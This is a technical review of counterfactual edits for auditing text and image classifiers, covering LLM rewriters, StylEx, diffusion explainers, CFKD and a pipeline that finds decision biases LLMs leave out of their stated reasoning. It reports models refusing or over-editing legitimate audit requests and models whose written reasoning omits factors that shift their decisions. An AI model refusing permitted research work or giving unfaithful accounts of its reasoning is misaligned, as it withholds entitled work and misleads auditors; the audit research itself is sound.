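On average across all models, tasks and three competing methods, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% in relative terms and lowered similarity to the original text by about 5%. Similarity fell more on news articles, from 0.71 for the single prompt to 0.46 for combined feedback, where 1 means the two texts have the same meaning. Turning a report on a war into a report on football means replacing most of it, so the flip is weak evidence of which words the classifier relies on.

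The gains seem to come mostly from checking and retrying. When the smaller OLMo2-7B wrote the edits, a single prompt flipped 30.8% of the news predictions. Repeated attempts with no feedback flipped 74.2%, and attempts guided by influential words (chosen by SHAP, a standard scoring method) flipped 80.2%. But feedback that listed random words flipped 79.4%, and for edits to the first sentence in inference, random words gave the best result of any kind of feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. Stopping at the first success also mattered, since further rounds sometimes undid a flip.

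Three people also rated edits to ten news articles on a six-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.1 for iFlip with written critiques, and 2.7 and 2.9 for two competing methods. The sample is tiny, although the raters agreed closely.

iFlip counts an edit as valid in the explanation sense, so a person still has to read the edits to find any that exploit a spurious feature. The flips cannot be averaged into an effect size either, because the search keeps going until it finds one. If iFlip flips 98% of a classifier's predictions, this shows only that almost every text has some edit that will do it.

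### Rewriters that follow instructions

Later work mostly uses a rewriter, a general language model instructed to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone. Researchers don't have to train a generator, and the instructions can name almost any attribute. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which states that a review was classified as negative and instructs the model to make minimal changes that would make the classification positive. In its example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The sentiment has changed as requested, but the new version keeps little of the original wording and no longer mentions the audience.

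More detailed instructions give the rewriter less freedom. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Opus to rewrite text for a task about people's occupations. One instruction is to change every signal of a person's gender, including pronouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses. Another is to remove the signals by writing "they" and reducing first names to an initial. A simple list of word swaps would probably miss the names in email addresses. The paper did not need a rewriter for maths problems in which the suspect feature was a sentence of opinion, because that sentence could be deleted or replaced exactly.

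*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) bases the instructions to the language model on a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. The prompt names the feature to change and lists the features to hold fixed, which are those that influence both that feature and the outcome. It can also list features that the change may affect. For example, if the prompt asks for better service in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a good edit is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". An edit that made the waiter friendly but left out the decor would be a failure.

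Adding an attribute can be easier than removing one. *RewardExplainer* had a judge model grade rewrites of answers on a ten-point scale. Rewrites made with plain instructions scored 9.4 for adding an attribute but 8.0 for removing one. A procedure that directs the rewriter to evidence in the text raised the removal score to 9.3 and had little effect on the score for additions. Removal may be harder because one added sentence is enough to make an answer sound overconfident, while removing overconfidence means finding every phrase that expresses it.

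Language models have also made large test sets practical. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) took 1,500 inference pairs and had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit each one twice, once for each of the other two labels. People reviewed only 10% of the resulting 3,000 items, and because the quality of that sample was good, the rest were not checked with a classifier.

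Other tests need edits that span a long document. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests programs that review scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini damaged the reasoning of real papers, for instance by changing their findings, in ways a sound reviewer should notice. A different model made edits that left the papers' soundness unchanged. The damaging edits were substantially better when they were made in several stages, each with its own request to the model. Annotators judged 91.3% of the edits to the research logic plausible and 88% correct, so reviewers may miss some edits because the edits themselves are faulty.

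### Edits made inside a model's representation

An instruction can be followed only as far as the rewriter recognises the signals of an attribute. Another approach changes the attribute in a model's internal numbers and turns the result back into text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, use an encoder, a network that converts a text s into a list of numbers enc(s). A function f alters those numbers so that they resemble the encoding of a text with a different attribute, and an inverter converts them back to words. The edited text is

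s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s))).

In the inverter, one language model generates a text from the numbers. The encoder converts that text back into numbers, and a second language model revises the text to reduce the difference between the two sets of numbers. Avitan and colleagues ran 20 rounds of revision on each text.

The method was tested on short online biographies. One version, called MiMiC, shifts the encodings of men's biographies until their mean and variance match those of women's, or the reverse. After the edit, human readers took 86% of the men's biographies to be about women, up from 10% before, and 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%. Another version, LEACE, is meant to erase gender by removing the information that a linear classifier could use to distinguish the two groups. After this edit, readers took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men and found only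 8% unclear.

The edits change much more than gender. The biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, mentions a professional honour for 2017–2018 and legal work on "a variety of different issues". The edited version moves Ms. Wax's honour to 2016 and adds specialities in employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. Some of these changes come from the inverter, which alters numbers, places and phrasing even when f does nothing. Avitan and colleagues measured its contribution by encoding and decoding biographies with no change in between. A profession classifier trained on these reconstructions reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals, so encoding and decoding alone loses information about people's work.

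Other changes come from what the encoder associates with gender. When doctors' biographies were changed from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms.", and "developer" grew more common in biographies changed from female to male. These changes can inform an auditor, who would probably not include "developer" in a list of gendered words. But they are a poor test of whether a classifier relies on gender. If a classifier stops predicting "physician" when "Dr. Lee" becomes "Ms. Lee", it may have responded only to the missing title.

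*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes a different approach that preserves more of the original. A language model picks each word partly at random. The method works out random numbers that would have led the model to write the original sentence, alters the model internally, and generates the sentence again with the same random numbers. If an alteration affected only gender, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia should come out almost unchanged, but the experiments found that common alterations had considerable side effects. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same kind of random numbers to produce versions of student writing that deserve a different score. Four evaluators rated these versions as closer to the originals than edits from a prompt asking for minimal changes.

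### Comparisons with human edits

To compare human and generated edits, researchers usually train one classifier on each kind and see which performs better on new texts. This is only indirect evidence of how well the edits would work in an audit. A few wrong labels among thousands of training examples may do little harm, but in an audit each one can look like an error by the classifier. Edits can also be useful tests but poor training data, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues found for hand-written inference edits.

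Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with edits from Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They trained RoBERTa classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech, using a mixture of original texts and edits, and tested them on datasets from other sources. Among classifiers trained on a single kind of edit, those trained on human edits did best, closely followed by those trained on ChatGPT's. For sexism, classifiers trained on a mixture of human and machine edits did better still.

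Their check of the labels is more relevant to auditing. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to change the correct label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. For all three generators together, the failure rates were 57% and 70%, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 averaged roughly 80%. The comparison is a little unfair to Polyjuice, which was not instructed to change the label. Flan-T5 was, but it changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to say that men are less willing, which is still a generalisation about the sexes.

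ChatGPT had a better record but made larger edits. It changed about 12 tokens per text for sexism, where people changed about 2, and about 15 for hate speech, where people changed about 7. The two weaker models changed fewer than 3 tokens per text in both tasks, which was often too few to affect the label.

*LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off in newer models. The prompt included a human-written example and asked the model to identify the important words, find replacements, and substitute them. The table shows the size of the edit (word changes divided by the length of the original) and the percentage of edits that a strong classifier assigned to the new label. The inference results are for edits to the second sentence.

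| Writer | Film reviews: size | Film reviews: flips | Inference: size | Inference: flips | Hate speech: size | Hate speech: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 85.7 | 0.19 | 79.8 | 0.31 | 87.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 79.5 | 0.19 | 41.5 | 0.16 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 94.0 | 0.21 | 65.9 | 0.49 | 76.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.37 | 93.5 | 0.23 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 95.1 | 0.46 | 44.1 | 0.69 | 67.4 |

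The generated texts were fluent, sometimes more so than the human ones, but often not minimal. A size above 1 means more word changes than the original had words, so Llama-2 was in effect writing new reviews.

The machine edits may have had high flip rates on film reviews because they were easy to classify, not because they were better. A flip requires the classifier to recognise the new label, which is easy when a review has been rewritten entirely in glowing terms. Gardner's expert edits of film reviews had a flip rate of 81.2%, lower than those of the crowd workers and most of the models. Since the experts took care to change the correct label, many of their edits that did not flip the prediction probably exposed classifier errors, which are what an auditor hopes to find.

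The inference edits had more serious faults. To make the second sentence follow from the first, models sometimes copied one sentence over the other, which is logically correct but useless as a test. Other edits were nonsensical negations or sentences that contradicted themselves. Machine edits of film reviews were nearly as good as human ones for training. For inference, training on human edits to both sentences raised accuracy on human-edited second sentences from 59.8% to 70.5%, while training on such edits from any of the models lowered it to 54.5% or less.

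Safety training creates another problem for anyone auditing a content filter. Llama-2 refused to produce any hate-speech edits, and ChatGPT refused some requests to make a text hateful while accepting others with the same wording. GPT-4 removed references to torture and sex from film reviews when it was supposed to change only the sentiment. An auditor using such edits could conclude that a classifier responds to sentiment when it is responding to the removal of those references.

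### Whether the gap has closed

One of the newest comparisons comes from the iFlip experiments, in which OLMo2-7B wrote the edits. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on originals alone, on originals plus human edits, and on originals plus iFlip's edits, then tested them on human-edited texts. For film reviews, the accuracies were 50.1%, 91.3% and, with the best form of feedback, 90.9%. For inference, they were 33.9%, 57.0% and 36.9% when the second sentence was edited, and 33.4%, 50.9% and 33.0% when the first was edited. Random guessing among the three inference labels would score about 33%. Wang and colleagues describe the advantage of human edits as marginal, which is fair for reviews but not for inference.

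Classifiers trained on human edits have an advantage on tests of human-edited texts, because such edits have a style of their own. This advantage cannot fully explain their higher scores, because the classifier trained on human edits of the second sentence also did better on ordinary inference pairs, scoring 58.4% compared with 44.1% for the best classifier trained on iFlip's edits.

OLMo2-7B is a small model, and the generators in the 2023 and 2024 comparisons are several generations old. Current models are far better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the gap on inference may well be smaller now, but these comparisons cannot show whether it is. They also cover only English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that generated edits usually flip labels most often in English. On inference, the gap in flip rate between widely used languages and those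 with less training data reached about 16 percentage points and grew with model size. On a topic-classification dataset it shrank, and Llama 3.3 70B had its highest flip rate in Swahili.

Human edits are also imperfect, since a person who reverses the verdict of a long negative review can easily leave a negative remark in the middle. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested recent language models on published pairs of original and edited reviews. The models were 78% to 90% accurate on reviews edited from negative to positive, and 94% to 98% accurate on the rest. In 83 of the edited reviews, their explanations mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm.

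### Measuring effects with generated edits

Gat and colleagues compared human and generated edits using CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews in which people had changed one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). For each review, they measured how much the human edit changed a sentiment model's output and how much a generated edit of the same aspect changed it. If the two effects are equal, the generated edit is as good as the human one for auditing the model, even if their wording differs.

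They repeated this for five sentiment models and 24 types of change, and combined three measures of the difference between the effects, where zero is a perfect match. ChatGPT's average error was 0.32 with instructions alone and 0.30 with three examples. T5, a much smaller model that they trained on human edits from the same dataset, had an error of 0.28, which fell to 0.24 when they averaged the effects of ten generated edits. They also tried matching, which replaces the edit with an existing review that resembles the original but differs in the chosen aspect. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for picking a review at random. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits, which matters for an audit of millions of texts.

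Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, got the opposite ranking when they replaced the human edits with a simulation. They wrote equations for how a person's features influence one another, and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a job application, an interview with a nurse or a forum post about symptoms. To make a counterfactual, they changed one feature, recalculated the features that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and personal details. Measured against these texts, generated edits had an average error of 0.55, while the best of the matching methods had 0.34. Generated edits also put pairs of effects in the right order only about half the time (0.49, against 0.74 for matching).

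Toker and colleagues, whose own texts average more than 300 words, suggest that rewriters did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human editors, particularly on short, simple reviews. But the simulation also sets a different task. In its job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing a candidate's gender can also change their degree. The rewriter was allowed to alter such features but would have had to guess how. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender itself would keep the degree the same, so an edit that scores badly in the simulation could be the right one for that purpose.

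## Image edits found by following the classifier

Images are harder to edit by hand than sentences. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Sunday" is easy, but enlarging a cat's pupils means repainting them with the right colour and reflections, or the classifier may respond to flaws in the edit. Gardner's team avoided this by replacing whole photographs. That works for testing accuracy, but two photographs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature the classifier used.

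Deciding what to change is also harder in an image, because it isn't made up of meaningful units like words, and many visual features have no common name. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that in fields such as medical imaging, people may not know which visual attributes matter, or may have no labelled examples of them. Heatmaps, the most common visual explanations, mark the regions that influenced the output, but they can't show that the size or colour of something mattered, or how to change it. The methods below use the classifier's output to find an edit, and a person then works out what changed by looking at the result.

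### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, which builds on an image generator called StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a network that generates images trains against another that distinguishes them from real ones. A long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls the generator. Changing one coordinate often changes a single visible attribute. But StyleGAN2 normally trains without a classifier, so it may have no coordinate for a fine detail that a particular classifier depends on.

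StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the generator's training. An encoder E converts an image x into a list of numbers. The generator G receives these numbers together with the classifier's output C(x), and produces a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, which favours realistic images, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator well behaved. L_rec measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original in its pixels, in perceptual similarity and in the encoder's output. The new term is

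L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the two images. It is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they diverge. If the generator leaves the signs of disease out of a retina, the classifier's output changes and the loss rises.

After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for coordinates that, when changed, raise the classifier's score for a class y, such as "dog". It starts with images that the classifier puts in another class, then works as follows.

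1. Move each coordinate up and down in each image, and record the change in the classifier's score for y.
2. Average the changes over all the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, and select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
3. Remove the images in which this change raised the score by more than a set threshold, since the coordinate already explains them.
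4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

Removing the explained images makes the list more varied. Otherwise the list could fill up with coordinates that all affect the same easily flipped images, and a feature that matters only for other images might never appear.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top attributes included the shape of the eyes, pointed or dropped ears, and an open or closed mouth. For a classifier of perceived age, the top attribute was glasses. For diseased leaves and a diabetic eye condition, the top attributes matched known signs of disease. The attributes that matter most on average may not be the most important for a given image, so StylEx can also rank attributes for one image or combine several of them. The classifier changed its label for one leaf from "sick" to "healthy" only after three edits were made together,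 each of which had a small effect by itself.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes. In the first, participants watched two animations of the same attribute, then picked which of two further animations showed it again. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. With an earlier way of selecting coordinates, this was true of fewer than half the coordinates.

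The naming study covered only faces, cats and dogs, because most people have words for their features, so it provides little evidence about retinas or leaves, where the lack of names is the main difficulty. Neither study could rule out off-target changes. If a coordinate that added glasses also made the skin slightly rougher, participants would still have said "glasses", while the classifier might have responded to the skin.

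The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images whose classification flipped when up to ten attributes changed. Both columns use AttFind and differ only in how the generator was trained.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Perceived age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
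| Sick and healthy leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Diabetic eye condition | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Including the classifier in the generator's training hardly mattered for faces, because any good face generator has to learn their main attributes. It mattered a lot for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy-looking eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to flip the classifier's label on 94% of those images.

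### Searching for an unknown bias

AttFind can select only from the generator's existing coordinates. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, search every direction in a generator's latent space. They also use generators that others had already trained, so an auditor doesn't need to build one for each classifier.

The method starts at a random point z, which corresponds to one generated image, and takes N steps along a direction w. The result is a series of images that change gradually, for instance from a young face to an old one. The classifier P scores each image, and the search adjusts w to minimise

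L_V = −log [ (1/(N−1)) Σ |P(G(z + αᵢ₊₁w)) − P(G(z + αᵢw))| ],

where w has length one and αᵢ is the distance travelled by step i. The loss is low when the classifier's output changes a lot from one image to the next.

With this loss alone, a search on a gender classifier would find the direction that turns men into women, which affects the classifier most but reveals no bias. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for overlap between w and the direction of the attribute the classifier is supposed to predict. The penalty can also cover biases the auditor already knows about, which pushes the search towards new ones. A person then looks at the series and names what changes.

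When the penalty covered age, glasses, pose and smiling, the search on gender classifiers found lighting and a direction that people described as baldness or hair length. On standard object and scene classifiers, it found the shade of a cat's fur, the layout of a conference room, the number of beds in a bedroom, and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower. An auditor probably would not have listed most of these in advance.

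Ten people named the changes in image series from this method and a competing one, without knowing which was which. For the scenes and objects, most agreed on the attributes above, but for the competing method's series they gave varied answers or said "cannot tell". The results for faces were less clear. In one of the four face experiments, the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude. The hair direction made men balder but changed the length of women's hair, and in at least one other series a beard changed along with the intended attribute.

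Li and Xu also trained classifiers on data with a planted bias and measured how closely w matched the direction of the planted attribute, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on another. A random direction would average about 0.26, because these generators had only ten dimensions. The search avoided the predicted attribute better than its competitors, but these averages are no evidence that it found the planted bias, so the main evidence for the method is the pictures that people could name.

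### Guiding a diffusion model

Most recent work uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. To edit an existing image, a program adds some noise to it, then steers the noise removal towards an image that the classifier will put in a different class.

The classifier's gradient steers the edit by showing how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Following the gradient directly will flip most classifiers' predictions, but usually through an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern spread over the image that people can hardly see. Such an edit reveals no feature that anyone could name.

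Guided diffusion reduces this problem by calculating the gradient through the denoising steps. Each update has the form

z ← z − γ∇(f ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε),

where z is the current image, f is the score for the class to move away from, d is one denoising step, ε is the added noise and γ is the size of the update. The gradient now gives the effect of a change after the model has cleaned the image. Changes that look like noise mostly disappear in the cleaning, so the updates favour ones that belong in a realistic picture.

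Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that keeping edits realistic is not enough, because classifiers also behave erratically on some realistic images. A search for the smallest realistic edit that flips the output can easily end at one of these images. To measure how often this happens, they trained a copy of each classifier to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network's weights will probably not flip the copy's output, whereas a clear change to someone's mouth should flip both.

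They compared three earlier diffusion methods (DiME, FastDiME and ACE) with their own, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images whose classification flipped, and the second is the percentage of those flips that also worked on the copy.

| Classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 93 |
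| Blond hair | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 51 / 80 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag as a spurious feature | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 34 / 56 | 94 / 100 |
| Cancer in tissue, with the hospital as a spurious feature | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 57 / 29 | 53 / 100 |

The flip rate alone can be misleading. DiME flipped 89% of the faces with copyright tags, but only about 11% of all the faces had a flip that carried over to the copy. The three earlier methods did worst on the classifiers with a spurious feature, which are the ones that most need explaining in an audit.

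SCE's main protection is a smoothed stand-in for the classifier, a second network trained to match the classifier's outputs on blended and deliberately perturbed images. This training removes many of the small irregularities. The search follows the stand-in's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. After every step, SCE restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change, which limits the edit to a few places. When it generates a second edit of the same image, it blocks the changes made in the first. For a classifier of blond hair, this produced one edit that changed the hair colour and another that changed how male or female the face looked.

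Removing these parts one at a time showed what each contributes. The test used synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. The full method flipped the classifier's prediction on every image, and 96% of those flips carried over to the copy. Without the diffusion model, the method flipped 49% of the predictions, and 41% of those flips carried over. Without the smoothed stand-in, it flipped 2%.

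### True and false counterfactuals

Researchers call an edit that flips the classifier's prediction a true counterfactual if it changes the feature that determines the correct label, and a false counterfactual if it changes only something else. In the earlier face example, the edit that reshaped the mouth is a true counterfactual and the edit that changed the watermark is a false one. The word "false" is unfortunate, because false counterfactuals are the ones that expose spurious features.

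These edits can also help remove the dependency. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) do this with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Suppose a classifier of hair colour has seen very few blond men and treats looking male as evidence against blond hair. An edit that changes its prediction for a picture of a blond woman to "not blond" may produce a picture of a blond man. A teacher, ideally a person who knows the subject, sees that the hair is still blond and labels the picture "blond". The picture is then added to the training data, and the classifier is retrained.

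The teacher needs no knowledge of machine learning and doesn't have to suspect anything about gender beforehand. The edits also supply pictures that go against the spurious correlation, and in the experiments, CFKD still worked when the original data contained no such pictures.

Ordinary validation data usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so CFKD measures progress by the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher judges to be true. This share should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the right feature, because flipping its prediction should then require changing that feature.

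The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared CFKD with four other correction methods on five image tasks. Two are the smile classifier with a watermark and the blond-hair classifier, where gender is the spurious feature. The third uses the synthetic squares, where the square's brightness determines the class and the background's brightness is spurious. The other two use medical images. One is detecting breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals whose slides have different tints. The other is identifying the growth stage of ovarian follicles, which depends on their layers of cells but correlates with their size.

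Every task except the follicles had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the two-sided version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of cases, leaving eight training images in each of the two groups that broke the pattern. In the one-sided version, the feature was rare in one class and present in half the images of the other. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

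| Task | Uncorrected | Best of the four other methods | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, two-sided | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, one-sided | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer, two-sided | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
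| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine cases, although the other methods had correct labels for the spurious feature and CFKD had none. It failed on the one-sided cancer data, where average accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

These results are less independent than the title suggests. The study shares two authors with the 2025 paper, and its CFKD scores for the four two-sided tasks and the follicles are identical to the earlier ones. The teacher was also another classifier rather than a person, and the researchers had trained it on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it directly, so the scores show what CFKD might achieve with a tireless and very accurate expert. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, that expert would have to give 4,000 verdicts, which would take about five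 and a half hours at five seconds each.

The 2025 paper tested a human teacher only on the squares, where anyone can see which part became brighter. The human verdicts improved the classifier, while random verdicts reduced it to chance, so the benefit came from the verdicts and not merely from having more pictures. The quality of the edits mattered just as much. On the two-sided cancer task, replacing SCE with ACE left accuracy at 55.3%, while DiME and FastDiME lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

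### Faster edits and fewer verdicts

SCE produces about one edit every 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is slow for an audit that needs thousands. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiDAE, a faster system that makes edits without using gradients. A large pretrained image model converts the picture into a list of numbers, much as Avitan and colleagues did with biographies. A dictionary supplies directions in which to change those numbers, each ideally corresponding to one concept. DiDAE moves the numbers along one direction, as far as the most extreme value found in real images, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. DiDAE made 48 edits per second on the squares, but on the cancer images it was only about 17 times as fast as SCE.

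DiDAE can also rank the directions by their effect on a classifier. A simple approximation of the classifier predicts which edits should flip the classifier's output, and DiDAE generates the edited pictures. A flip counts only if the real classifier changes its output on the finished picture and the picture, converted back into numbers, has moved in the intended direction. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using data in which a jet of water indicated the class. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, and 92 passed both checks. For another direction, with the uninformative automatic label "hertfordshire", four of 309 predicted flips passed.

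On ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars, the ranking found two spurious features: graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported, and railway tracks, which was new. Interpreting the second feature required looking at the edited images. Most showed a view along a receding track, often with no railway car, which the classifier labeled as a freight car. These edits are far from minimal. Many recompose the whole scene, so they are weak evidence about the rails themselves. CFKD then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The groups with tracks contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, so correcting a single image could account for this gain.

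Each edit comes with its direction, so a person can judge a whole direction from a page of before-and-after pictures instead of judging every edit. On the squares, CFKD removed about 80% of the classifier's errors either way. On blond hair, it removed 21% of the errors when the person judged whole directions and 33% when they judged every edit, because the directions mixed several attributes and one verdict had to cover them all.

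None of the automatic checks fully excludes adversarial edits, because some meaningless patterns fool many networks at once, including the copy used to detect them. For the blond-hair classifier, 97% of SCE's flips carried over to a copy, compared with 83% of DiDAE's. Yet SCE often painted masks and odd textures on the faces, and using its edits to correct the classifier removed only 23% of the errors, compared with 36% for DiDAE. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether the edits improve accuracy on real images, because a meaningless pattern should not help a classifier learn the right feature. They acknowledge that this measure is coarse and depends on the teacher, and propose a blinded study in which people would judge unselected edits from every method.

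## Systems that choose which features to test

The image methods find a change that matters to the classifier and leave a person to describe it. With text, an auditor can start with the description. A language model proposes features in words, so nobody has to list them beforehand. A rewriter then adds or removes each feature, and the audited model's outputs show which ones matter. But a system that tests a hundred features will find a few that seem to matter by chance, and much of the design goes into deciding which effects are real.

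### Proposing features from the inputs

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that chooses which features to test in language models that make a yes/no decision and write out their reasoning. They looked for features that change the decision but which the model does not give as a reason. They call these "unverbalized biases", using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

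They audited seven models on three tasks. In the first, the model decides whether to interview each candidate from a set of 1,336 résumés, taken from the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks. In the other two, it approves or rejects 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

For each task, the pipeline sorts the inputs into ten clusters by meaning and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and lists features that a "malicious or biased human" might react to without admitting it. It is not given the audited models' decisions. For each feature, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to produce two versions of each input. After the pipeline merged duplicates and discarded features whose edits changed too much else, 90 features remained for hiring,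 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

The pipeline then runs the audited model on both versions of 200 inputs. It drops features that look unlikely to show an effect, doubles the number of new inputs at each stage, and continues for four to six stages, until it has used all the inputs or has no features left to test.

### Testing many features at once

The pipeline applies McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no outcomes, to each feature. In an invented example, a model decides on 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in tone, with one version formal and the other casual.

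| | Approves casual version | Rejects casual version |
|---|---|---|
| Approves formal version | 330 | 70 |
| Rejects formal version | 35 | 565 |

The model approves 400 formal versions and 365 casual ones, so the effect of formality is 3.5 percentage points. In 895 pairs the decision was the same both times, and McNemar's test ignores them. If tone made no difference, each of the other 105 pairs would be equally likely to flip in either direction, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

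(70 − 35)² / (70 + 35) ≈ 11.7.

A value this large would occur by chance with probability about 0.0006. If the same approval rates had come from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the probability would be about 0.11, which is weak evidence. Pairing is more sensitive because both versions describe the same applicant, so differences between applicants cancel out.

Adding poor guesses to the list of features makes the good ones harder to confirm, because the pipeline uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested. Formality passes when 50 features are tested and the threshold is 0.001, but fails when 100 are tested and the threshold is 0.0005, even though the model's decisions are the same.

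In one of their side experiments, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 features on loan decisions by the small model Gemma 2 9B. Presenting the applicant as female raised the approval rate by 2.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.003. The pipeline did not report this effect because testing 281 features lowered the significance threshold to about 0.0002. Someone who had tested only gender and a few other suspected features would have reported it.

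Checking the results after every stage also gives each feature more opportunities to pass by chance, so the pipeline uses O'Brien–Fleming spending, a rule from clinical trials that makes the threshold very strict at first and relaxes it as data accumulate. If the final threshold is 0.001, a feature can pass halfway through only with a p-value below about 0.000003. The pipeline also drops a feature when simulations show it has less than a 1% chance of ever passing. These two rules saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost $5,043 in model fees, or about $97 per finding.

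This design avoids false alarms but can miss real effects. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of the pairs flipping, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Most of the effects the pipeline found were smaller, so it probably missed others of similar size.

### Gender, race, and three new features

The seven models produced 52 findings in total, with effects from 1.5 to 6.0 points and an average of 3.4. Each effect in the table is the increase in the rate of favourable decisions when the input has the feature.

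| Feature | Task | Models affected | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
| Proficient English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
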